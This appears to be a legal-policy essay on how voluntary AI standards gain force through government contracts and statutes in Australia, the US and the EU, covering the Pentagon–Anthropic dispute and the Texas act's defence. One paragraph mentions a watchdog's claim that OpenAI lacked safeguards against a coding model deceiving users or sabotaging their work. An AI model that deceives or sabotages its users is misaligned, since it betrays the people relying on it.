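The template draws on two voluntary standards, one directly and one indirectly. An optional clause requires the supplier to run an AI management system in accordance with ISO/IEC 42001. The agency can demand evidence of this, with a suggested deadline of ten business days. The clause does not mention a certificate, so a supplier could offer its own documents. The template draws indirectly on the guardrails in the Voluntary AI Safety Standard by requiring the supplier to test in line with the AI Technical Standard, adopted in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Transformation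 Agency adopted technical standard for government’s use of Artificial Intelligence* describes the technical standard as aligned with the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. Some of the guardrails' content may therefore bind suppliers even though the government has since replaced them.

If the agency thinks a supplier may have broken any requirement, it can order a "cure plan". The supplier then has five days to explain the cause, propose a repair and show how it will prevent a repeat. The work is complete only when the agency confirms it in writing. The template also has clauses on termination for fault and on audits, including an optional clause on auditing the supplier's AI records.

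The contract bars suppliers from using certain products, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, anywhere in the supply chain for the service. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* warns that suppliers will have to show that they have checked for these products, and may not yet check for them in a way that can be audited.

The template has two sets of AI clauses, one for off-the-shelf products and one for customised or bespoke systems, and agencies are supposed to delete the set they don't need. But in the off-the-shelf set, the exception for harm that the agency itself causes cites a clause number from the other set. If an agency deleted the other set without correcting the number, the exception would refer to a clause that was no longer in the contract.

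The clauses are optional, so even demanding ones bind only the parties to contracts that include them. There appear to be no figures on how many contracts do, which makes it hard to judge how much this route matters in practice in Australia.

### What American agencies have to ask for

The US government gives its agencies firmer instructions in two memoranda that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

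The first requires agencies to take minimum precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The precautions include testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although a senior official can grant waivers.

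The buying memorandum extends some of this to suppliers. For solicitations issued since about the start of October 2025, agencies must include contract terms that let them meet the precautions for high-impact systems. They must also stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. Neither memorandum makes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or adherence to NIST's AI framework a general condition of sale, but an agency could ask for either as evidence that a supplier can do the required work.

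A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, shows how a change in political priorities can reach suppliers through contracts. It carries out an executive order against "woke AI" by requiring agencies that buy large language models to include contract terms on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The Australian template requires suppliers to look for uncontrolled bias in their training data and reduce it as far as is reasonable. One model could satisfy both governments, but a developer that sells to both has to document its work on bias for two buyers with different concerns.

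The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing arrangements for the whole federal government, published a draft of a standard AI clause in March, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) lists six core obligations in the draft, the first of which is to disclose the AI systems a contractor uses to do the work. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) points out that the clause would also have overridden a seller's own terms on AI. A developer whose standard licence restricted risky uses could therefore have lost those restrictions when it sold to an agency.

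GSA put off adopting the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). On 17 June it proposed a revised version. The new title mentions only the protection of data within large language models, but Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) still describes substantial duties on data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development. The clause was still a proposal in July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins reviewed it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). GSA does not appear to have made it final since, so federal suppliers' obligations still depend on their individual contracts.

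### Triple damages for a false cybersecurity score

The strongest precedent for enforcing a NIST document through a contract comes from cybersecurity. NIST Special Publication 800-171 lists 110 requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' own computers. NIST cannot make companies follow these requirements, but companies must follow them if they sign a defence contract with the usual cybersecurity clause.

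A contractor that ignores this clause risks liability under the False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War to deal with dishonest suppliers to the Union army. A contractor violates the Act by knowingly making a false claim for federal money, or a false statement that matters to the government's decision to pay. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The contractor owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of at least about $14,000 for each false claim. Private individuals, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers.

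MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, had to report how fully it had implemented the NIST requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110. According to the Justice Department, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told it that the real score was −142. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena about its cybersecurity. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which a whistleblower received $851,000.

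Settlements under the Act often come to about twice the government's loss. If this one did, the loss was around $2.3 million. Ordinary contract damages would have been limited to that amount, while triple damages after a trial would have been about $6.9 million. Penalties for a hypothetical 50 false invoices would have added at least $700,000.

The Justice Department has announced a series of similar settlements with defence contractors and universities:

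| Contractor | Date | Amount | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million | It misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts |
| Penn State University | October 2024 | $1.25 million | It failed to carry out required controls on 15 contracts or subcontracts |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | It reported a score of 104 and left it uncorrected |
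| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Raytheon used a non-compliant internal system for work on 29 contracts and subcontracts |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | It reported a score of 98 for a computing environment that did not exist |

These sums are small for a company the size of Raytheon, but the cases deal with two weaknesses of ordinary contracts. The government could act without waiting for a successful cyberattack, and the reward gives insiders, who know whether the controls exist, a reason to report missing ones. Contractors object that the government lost nothing because it got the research or equipment it ordered. The government answers that it paid for secure work and received something less valuable. Because most cases settle, courts have had little chance to decide how much less the insecure work is worth.

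No settlement of this kind appears to have concerned an AI standard. The cybersecurity requirements are unusually easy to enforce under the Act because each is worth a fixed number of points, so a consultant can recalculate a contractor's score and show that the reported figure was wrong. Nobody could do that with NIST's AI framework, because it lets each company set its own limits. It would be easier to catch a supplier that billed an agency for safety tests it never ran or claimed a certificate it did not hold.

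Australia has no equivalent of the US False Claims Act. An Australian agency with a dishonest supplier can rely on its contract, the ban on misleading conduct in trade and, in serious cases, the criminal law of fraud. It cannot recover triple damages, and an employee who reports the problem gets no share of any money recovered.

### Private buyers

Companies can write the same standards into their purchase contracts, and some large ones do. Microsoft's supplier vetting programme, for example, refers to ISO/IEC 42001 for some suppliers of AI systems. But no published survey appears to measure how often private buyers ask for the standard or reject suppliers that don't meet it.

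Because so few suppliers hold a certificate, buyers probably ask about the standard in a questionnaire and accept an explanation instead. Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, expect other customers to copy the Australian government's clauses at least in part. These lawyers draft such contracts and their forecast is reasonable, but it is not evidence that customers have copied the clauses.

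A customer's bargaining power probably matters more than whether a good clause exists. A bank can send a small software company forty pages of conditions, but a dental practice that subscribes to a chatbot accepts the developer's terms, with whatever safeguards the developer chose.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A powerful buyer can also use its contracts to remove a safeguard. The US military began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the department uses of Claude that ordinary customers didn't have, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

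Those two limits were Anthropic's own, not taken from NIST, ISO or any other published standard. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes them as purely contractual, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used its model. In the other contracts discussed here, the buyer is the one who struggles to check whether the seller has kept its word.

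In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to put similar wording in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

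After Anthropic refused, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The department based its designations on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts.

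The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The government had first argued that Anthropic might access Claude through a back door after installation. It later backed away from this argument, and the court held that no such access existed. That left the department's claim that it could not trust a company that had become hostile in the press.

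On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its information systems posed a national-security risk of the kind the statute covers (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block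 US Supply-Risk Label*).

Supporters of the department focus on who should decide how a country fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that the military faces uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses. An officer who relies on Claude in an operation does not want to find out halfway through that the supplier reads its terms differently. Voters can also remove a government, but they have no say over Anthropic's usage policy.

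Anthropic objects more to the penalty than to the principle. Its petition to the appeals court, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns of uncertainty for other contractors. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observes that the department could have taken the milder step of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement, but chose a rarely used security law instead.

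Both sides accept that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. The California court said so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another one. Neither ruling gives a seller the right to impose a safeguard on an unwilling buyer. The dispute is over whether a buyer that fails to get the terms it wants may also label the seller a danger and keep it out of other companies' defence work. That power could discourage safeguards far more than one lost sale would, because a developer would have to weigh each restriction against its whole defence business, including sales through partners.

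Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in place. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

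A contract binds the parties to the terms they sign, and the party with more bargaining power has more influence over those terms. The Australian template requires a circuit breaker because the agency that drafted it wanted one. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits and wrote "any lawful use" into its contracting policy. Even the Australian template gives little weight to a seller's own safeguards, since it makes a developer's usage policy unenforceable if an agency's staff accept it by clicking "I agree". A developer that wants to forbid a dangerous use has to persuade the agency to accept the restriction in writing and list it in the contract.

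## Statutes that name a voluntary standard

A legislature can give a voluntary standard legal effect for every company that a statute covers, without bargaining with any developer. Consumer, privacy and negligence law can give a standard legal effect incidentally, but a statute that names one does so deliberately, and its drafters have to decide what a company gains by following the standard or loses by ignoring it.

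Lawmakers have tried four main designs for AI:

| Design | Law | Role of the standard | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Companies must run a risk programme that is reasonable in light of it | Colorado repealed it before it took effect |
| Defence | Texas's AI act | Following it can help a company escape liability for a violation that the company finds itself | In force since 1 January 2026 |
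| Presumption | The EU's AI Act | A high-risk system that follows an approved standard counts as lawful until someone shows otherwise | Duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
| Disclosure | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish how they use outside standards | California's is in force; New York's starts on 1 January 2027 |

### Colorado's risk programme

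The Colorado General Assembly (2024) required companies to run a risk management programme if they deployed "high-risk" systems, which help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The aim was to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment by such systems. The programme had to be "reasonable considering" the guidance in a recognised framework, the company's size, the kind of systems it used and the sensitivity of its data. The act named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, but it also accepted another recognised framework that was at least as strict as the act, or one that the state's attorney general designated.

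The statute required every covered company to have a programme, and the framework was one of several factors in judging whether that programme was good enough. A lender with sixty employees and one scoring model could have done less than a national bank and still complied. This requirement was looser than Fryc suggests in describing it as mandating adherence to the frameworks.

The act also gave a deployer that met all its duties, including yearly impact assessments and notices to consumers, a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. A company that had broken the act could defend itself by proving that it had found the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, had fixed it, and otherwise complied with a recognised framework.

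A company could have based its risk programme on either NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but for this defence the act listed NIST's framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that had relied on NIST's alone might have had no defence. Both protections applied only when the attorney general sued, so they would not have helped an employer against a rejected applicant who brought an ordinary discrimination claim.

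None of this took effect. The Colorado General Assembly first moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which doesn't mention NIST, ISO or any other standard. It drops the risk programme, the impact assessments, the duty of reasonable care, and the presumption and defence that went with them. From 1 January 2027, companies must instead tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has thirty days to explain the system's role. That person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". Complying with the new act is not a defence to a claim under any other law.

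The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains why Colorado repealed and replaced its AI Act in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Governor Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" on the day he signed the original act, and set up a working group to revise it. Industry also pushed hard for changes. Elon Musk's company xAI then asked a federal court to block the act, and the attorney general agreed to delay enforcement while the court considered the request.

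These objections were to the act's cost and breadth, not to NIST or ISO in particular, so the repeal is weak evidence against naming a standard in a statute. Colorado's choice of what to keep is more informative. It kept the requirements to give notices and explanations, and a rejected applicant can tell whether these arrived. It dropped the requirement for internal risk management, which makes up most of a voluntary standard and is very hard for an outsider to see.

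Montana still has a much narrower duty of this type, which applies to critical infrastructure controlled by an AI system. Under *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) in the Montana Code Annotated, the deployer must write a reasonable risk management policy that "considers" NIST's framework, an ISO standard or another recognised framework. It has to do so only "after deploying the system", and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, legislators removed the original bill's requirement that operators be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control.

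Montana's code also miscites ISO/IEC 42001 as "ISO/IEC 4200". ISO 4200 gives dimensions for steel tubes. A court would no doubt read the number as 42001, but the error suggests that nobody checked the reference very carefully.

### Reading section 552.105(e) of the Texas act

Texas started with a bill much like Colorado's. Driscoll (2026) recounts in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* that the original December 2024 version included impact assessments and mandatory bias testing. After industry resistance, its sponsor filed a far shorter bill in March 2025. The resulting law, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, does not require companies to follow a standard. It mainly prohibits a short list of intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group.

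A standard appears only in section 552.105(e), on defences. A defendant "may not be found liable" if somebody else misused its system, or if "the defendant discovers a violation of this chapter through" one of these:

- (A) feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes there has been a violation;
- (B) testing, including adversarial or red-team testing;
- (C) following guidelines set by the relevant state agencies;
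- (D) "if the defendant substantially complies with the most recent version of" NIST's Generative AI Profile, or another recognised risk framework, "an internal review process".

Item (D) protects a defendant that discovers a violation through an internal review process, but only if the defendant substantially complies with the NIST profile. Even perfect compliance doesn't help under (D) unless the company discovers its own violation. A company that finds the violation by testing is protected even if it follows no framework.

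| How the violation came to light | Company follows a recognised framework | Company follows none |
|---|---|---|
| The company's internal review | Protected | Not protected |
| The company's testing, or feedback from a user | Protected | Protected |
| Only through the attorney general's investigation | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

The last row includes the word "probably" because a defendant could argue that the attorney general is also a "person who believes a violation has occurred", so that the official notice of a violation counts as feedback. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, since the attorney general must send a notice before suing, and accepting the argument would therefore make every defendant immune.

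Unlike Colorado's defence, Texas's does not require the company to fix the violations it finds. Read literally, it would let a developer discover a violation through testing, leave the system running and still avoid liability. A judge would probably try to avoid that result, because the act also calls for a broad reading that protects people from foreseeable risks.

It is also unclear what a company could discover, because most of the prohibitions depend on intent and a company usually knows what it intends. The defence makes more sense for a large company whose managers find out that one team built a system for a forbidden purpose, or for a firm that bought the system from someone else.

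### What the commentators told their readers

Several published summaries make the Texas defence sound easier to obtain than it is. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) presents either testing or substantial compliance with the NIST profile as enough. Its quotation from the act ends with "an internal review process", but the firm's sentence leaves those words grammatically unconnected to the rest. Gollwitzer (2025), in *Texas 89th Legislature*, omits them and also treats compliance as sufficient. Fryc similarly describes an affirmative defence for companies that comply with NIST's framework.

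Subsection (c) of the act gives everyone a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, with no conditions. Discovering a violation under subsection (e) leads to a bar on liability, which is stronger. Driscoll makes a different mistake, writing that companies gain the presumption by complying with NIST's framework or finding violations through testing.

Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) is the summary closest to the statute's text. It describes a safe harbour for companies that identify their own violations and ties the framework only to internal review. It also refers to companies that "discover and cure" violations, adding that the act sets no period for the cure, but subsection (e) does not require a cure. A separate section gives a company sixty days to cure a violation after the attorney general's notice, whether or not the company follows a standard.

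A company that read only the summaries might spend its budget on matching its paperwork to the NIST profile and neglect testing, even though under the act's text testing protects the company without any paperwork. It might also pick the wrong document, because the act names the Generative AI Profile, which is a poor fit for a model that scores loan applications. The main NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 would presumably count as other recognised frameworks. Australia's six practices might count too, because the act doesn't specify who must recognise a framework.

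### How much the Texas defence is worth

A company that fails to cure a violation owes $10,000 to $12,000 if the court considers the violation curable and $80,000 to $200,000 if not. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The defence removes these penalties only in actions under that section of the act.

The attorney general can also use other laws. In October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection laws, alleging deceptive marketing about safety and a failure to protect young users (Kite 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). Subsection (e) gives no protection against a consumer protection claim, however closely a developer follows NIST. Driscoll points out that a case is also easier to prove under the consumer statute, because the statute doesn't depend on the same kind of intent.

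Only the attorney general can enforce the AI act, so its force depends on one elected official's priorities. Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that when Paxton sued OpenAI, he was running for the US Senate with the backing of Elon Musk, whose companies compete with OpenAI. Paxton's office sued nobody and collected no penalties under the AI act in the act's first six months. No court appears to have interpreted subsection (e) yet, so the reading given here rests on the text alone.

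### Eight years of Ohio's cybersecurity defence

State cybersecurity laws have a longer record. Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018, gives a business an affirmative defence if it kept and followed a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. The defence applies when people whose personal information hackers stole sue the business in tort, alleging that its security was inadequate. Utah, Connecticut and Iowa later passed similar laws, though Connecticut's protects a business only from punitive damages.

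Ohio's defence goes further than the Texas AI defence because a business can raise it against injured people, not just the state. It is also based on the programme itself, so the business doesn't have to discover anything. The legislature declared that the act was an incentive and did not set a minimum standard, to stop plaintiffs from using the lack of a programme as proof of negligence.

No published ruling appears to have freed a company from liability because of Ohio's defence, despite thousands of data breaches since 2018. One likely reason is that a defendant has to prove that its security conformed to the framework, which takes documents and expert witnesses, so a judge can seldom decide the point early. By the time the evidence is ready, most cases have settled or failed for another reason, such as that the plaintiffs could not show harm. The defence may still lower settlements, but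 those are usually confidential. It may also have persuaded some businesses to improve their security, although no study appears to have isolated that effect.

AI companies will probably face the same difficulty. It is easier to check whether a business encrypts its customer records than whether it "substantially complies" with a framework that lets it choose its own tolerance for risk.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption in the EU

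The EU's AI Act offers more certainty, but for a narrower set of documents. The presumption of conformity applies only to systems that follow harmonised standards whose references the European Commission has published in the Official Journal. A regulator that thinks such a system still falls short has to show why.

No reference to ISO/IEC 42001 has been published in the EU's Official Journal under the AI Act, so complying with the standard does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act. The standard also covers different ground. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and to build in automatic logs, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. These requirements apply to the product, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the organisation's processes, though the work done to obtain it may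 help the provider meet them. CEN and CENELEC have drafted a separate quality-management standard, prEN 18286, for the AI Act.

The Commission originally wanted the standards for the EU's AI Act by April 2025, but they were still far from complete when the duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start those duties only after it had confirmed that standards or similar support were available, subject to a final deadline. The drafting committees' progress would then have helped to decide when legal duties took effect. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and toys.

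Because the Act relies on standards, people whom a faulty hiring system rejects have to wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection. Harmonised standards are optional, so companies could in principle have complied without them. But lawmakers accepted that general phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" were too uncertain to enforce until somebody had written down the details.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

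Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025. No harmonised standard covered these duties, so the Commission arranged for independent experts to draft a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

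A developer may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, because the Commission can find a signatory in violation without first rebutting a presumption. The main benefit of signing is a known way to demonstrate compliance. A developer that has not signed must find its own way and persuade the Commission that it is adequate.

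Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A developer can decline to sign the code, but the underlying duties apply either way, so the code is voluntary in a weaker sense than Australia's six practices.

### California and New York: publish it, then follow it

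California's SB 53, a disclosure law in force since 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes, among other things, how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (quoted in Fryc). The act doesn't name NIST or ISO, and a developer could presumably write that it uses very little from either.

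However, the developer must follow the framework it publishes, and each violation can cost it up to $1 million. If the developer commits in its framework to testing in line with a particular NIST document, that testing becomes its legal duty, although its competitors may have no similar duty.

SB 53 also directly prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The attorney general does not have to show that a consumer relied on the statement or would have cared about it, so a false claim in a technical document that few customers read could still be a violation.

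The largest developers in California can therefore no longer protect themselves by staying silent, as a cautious company can under ordinary consumer law. They can still protect themselves by writing vaguely, and the first public allegation under the act depended on unclear wording.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that the company's published framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving its users or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex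 could do so.

No public enforcement action appears to have followed. The dispute still matters because OpenAI both wrote the rule and explained what it meant. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. If they did the same with safety frameworks, developers would have a reason to write them clearly, but SB 53 does not direct courts to do so.

New York's RAISE Act will apply to developers above the same revenue threshold. According to Fryc's summary, they must disclose how they "handle" incorporating outside standards. They may not make false statements about their safety documents, and they must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with the fifteen days California usually allows. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

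### Whoever edits the standard changes the law

Colorado's repealed act referred to the "latest version" of the NIST framework. Montana's code uses the same words, and Texas refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile. When NIST publishes a new edition, the legal position in Montana and Texas can change without a vote in either legislature.

NIST is already revising its framework after the White House told it to remove subjects including diversity and misinformation. Colorado's act was meant to prevent discrimination. Had it survived, NIST could have followed White House instructions and reduced the guidance on bias in the document that Colorado companies had to consider. The act's other requirements, including yearly reviews for discrimination, would have remained, but a company could have used the new edition to argue that a less thorough programme was reasonable.

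In Texas, an edit to the NIST profile could not create a new violation, because the profile matters only to a defence, but it could make that defence easier or harder to establish. The current profile covers harmful bias and the spread of false information. If NIST deleted those parts, a company could stop work on both and still "substantially comply". If NIST added a demanding new test, a company that had met the old edition could lose its protection. The act doesn't specify whether the relevant edition is the one in force when the company acted, when it discovered the violation or when the state sued.

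A fixed edition becomes outdated. NIST published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023, before companies widely used AI agents that can browse the web and spend money. A statute tied to that version would reward companies for managing the risks of earlier systems until legislators amended it.

Lawmakers can limit both risks. US federal agencies that incorporate a standard into a regulation must identify the edition, and later revisions have no legal effect until the agency adopts them. Ohio's cybersecurity law follows new editions but gives businesses a year to adjust. In the EU, the Commission decides whether to publish a reference to a revised standard, so a public body reviews the text before it gains legal effect. Texas could have adopted any of these approaches, and the EU's would have made a state official responsible for reviewing NIST's changes.

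### Safe harbours as incentive and as immunity

Supporters of safe harbours argue that companies will do more to earn a guaranteed reward than to avoid a possible lawsuit. Critics answer that a company assured of protection has no reason to do more than the standard requires. Both can be right, depending on how often companies expect to pay for the harm they cause.

A made-up example shows why. A company's AI system has a 10% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. Following a standard costs $300,000 a year and lowers the chance to 6%. Testing beyond the standard costs another $200,000 a year and lowers it to 2%. A safe harbour removes all liability from a company that follows the standard, and the company picks the option that costs it least.

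| Share of harm the company expects to pay for | Cheapest choice without a safe harbour | Expected harm | Cheapest choice with a safe harbour | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Standard plus extra testing | $200,000 | Standard only | $600,000 |
| 40% | Neither | $1 million | Standard only | $600,000 |
| 20% | Neither | $1 million | Neither | $1 million |

If the company pays for all the harm it causes, following the standard and doing the extra testing costs it $500,000 in precautions and $200,000 in expected damages, less than the $1 million it would expect to pay if it did nothing. The safe harbour removes its financial reason to do the extra testing, so expected harm triples. If the company expects to pay for only 40% of the harm, doing nothing costs it $400,000, which is less than taking any precaution would cost without a safe harbour. With the safe harbour, following the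 standard costs only $300,000, so the company does that instead. With these figures, the safe harbour reduces harm if the company expects to pay for between 30% and about 63% of it, increases harm above that range, and has no effect below it.

AI companies have so far paid for little of the harm that people attribute to their systems, which favours the supporters. That could change as courts decide the current chatbot lawsuits, and a legislature that had already granted immunity might find it hard to take back. The example also assumes that following the standard lowers the risk. If a company can comply by writing policies and choosing lenient thresholds, it gets immunity for $300,000 without any benefit to the public.

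Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that Fryc describes would go much further than the Texas act by protecting companies from product liability claims by injured people. Developers would have to test and audit their systems and give the state attorney general a data sheet that includes red-teaming results. Deployers would mainly need a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards. Fryc groups these bills with the Texas act, but the Texas defence applies only when the attorney general sues under the act, so it does not limit injured people's claims. Under the bills, a patient harmed by faulty diagnostic software could lose a claim because the hospital had the required framework.

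Texas rewards companies for finding their own problems, and Colorado would have done the same. This approach is easier to defend because it offsets companies' fear that their test reports will be used as evidence against them. Colorado's version was better because it also required companies to fix the problems they found.

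## Which parts of a standard existing law can enforce

Australia has no counterpart to the Texas act, which can protect a company that follows NIST's guidance. Its own AI guidance has to gain force from general laws on privacy, trade, discrimination and injury. A sceptic could argue that this link doesn't strengthen the guidance at all, but reduces it to what those laws already require:

1. A voluntary standard has no penalties of its own.
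2. Existing law enforces only its own concerns: deception, personal information, consumers' losses, discrimination and physical harm.
3. Companies put their effort where penalties fall.
4. Therefore, the parts of a standard that lie outside those concerns wither.

The conclusion depends on an unstated assumption about budgets as well as on the undisputed lack of penalties. Suppose a company spends 1,000 staff hours a year on Australia's ten guardrails, 100 on each. Fear of penalties then leads it to spend 50 more hours on each of four guardrails. If the total stays at 1,000, the other six lose 200 hours, a third of what they had. They lose nothing if the company hires someone to do the extra work. With a growing budget, the argument supports only the milder conclusion that the link does nothing for some practices.

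### The government's table of risks and laws

The 2024 standard from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources includes a table of risks and laws, which is a good starting point for checking how much of a standard falls outside existing law. The table lists six things that can go wrong: an insecure system, misleading output or statements, harmful output, misuse of data, biased or poor-quality output, and a system that some people cannot use. Beside each, it lists the general laws that might apply. For harmful output, these include product liability, negligence, criminal law, online safety law and defamation.

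Some of these laws, such as negligence and product liability, apply only after somebody has been harmed. But a company can breach its duty to secure personal information before any data is stolen, and it can break consumer law by misleading customers even if they lose no money.

In October 2025 the National Artificial Intelligence Centre added a seventh row to the table, covering dealings between companies in the AI supply chain. It also added work safety law, workplace agreements and the right to sue for serious invasions of privacy that began on 10 June 2025. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *The legal landscape for AI in Australia* still has the older six rows, so the centre's version is better to use.

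Neither version of the table has a row for a company that keeps no records, consults nobody or gives people no way to challenge a decision. Even the new supply-chain row lists no law that generally requires a developer to share its test results. The table is organized by harm, and neglecting these practices may not cause a distinct harm.

### The ten guardrails, scored

Each guardrail can have one of three scores, based on its main practice:

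- **Reached before harm:** a regulator could act against a company for neglecting the practice, even if nobody has suffered yet.
- **Reached only after harm:** somebody must first suffer an injury, a loss or unlawful treatment.
- **Not reached:** neglecting the practice is not unlawful under any general law, though it might be useful evidence in a case about something else.

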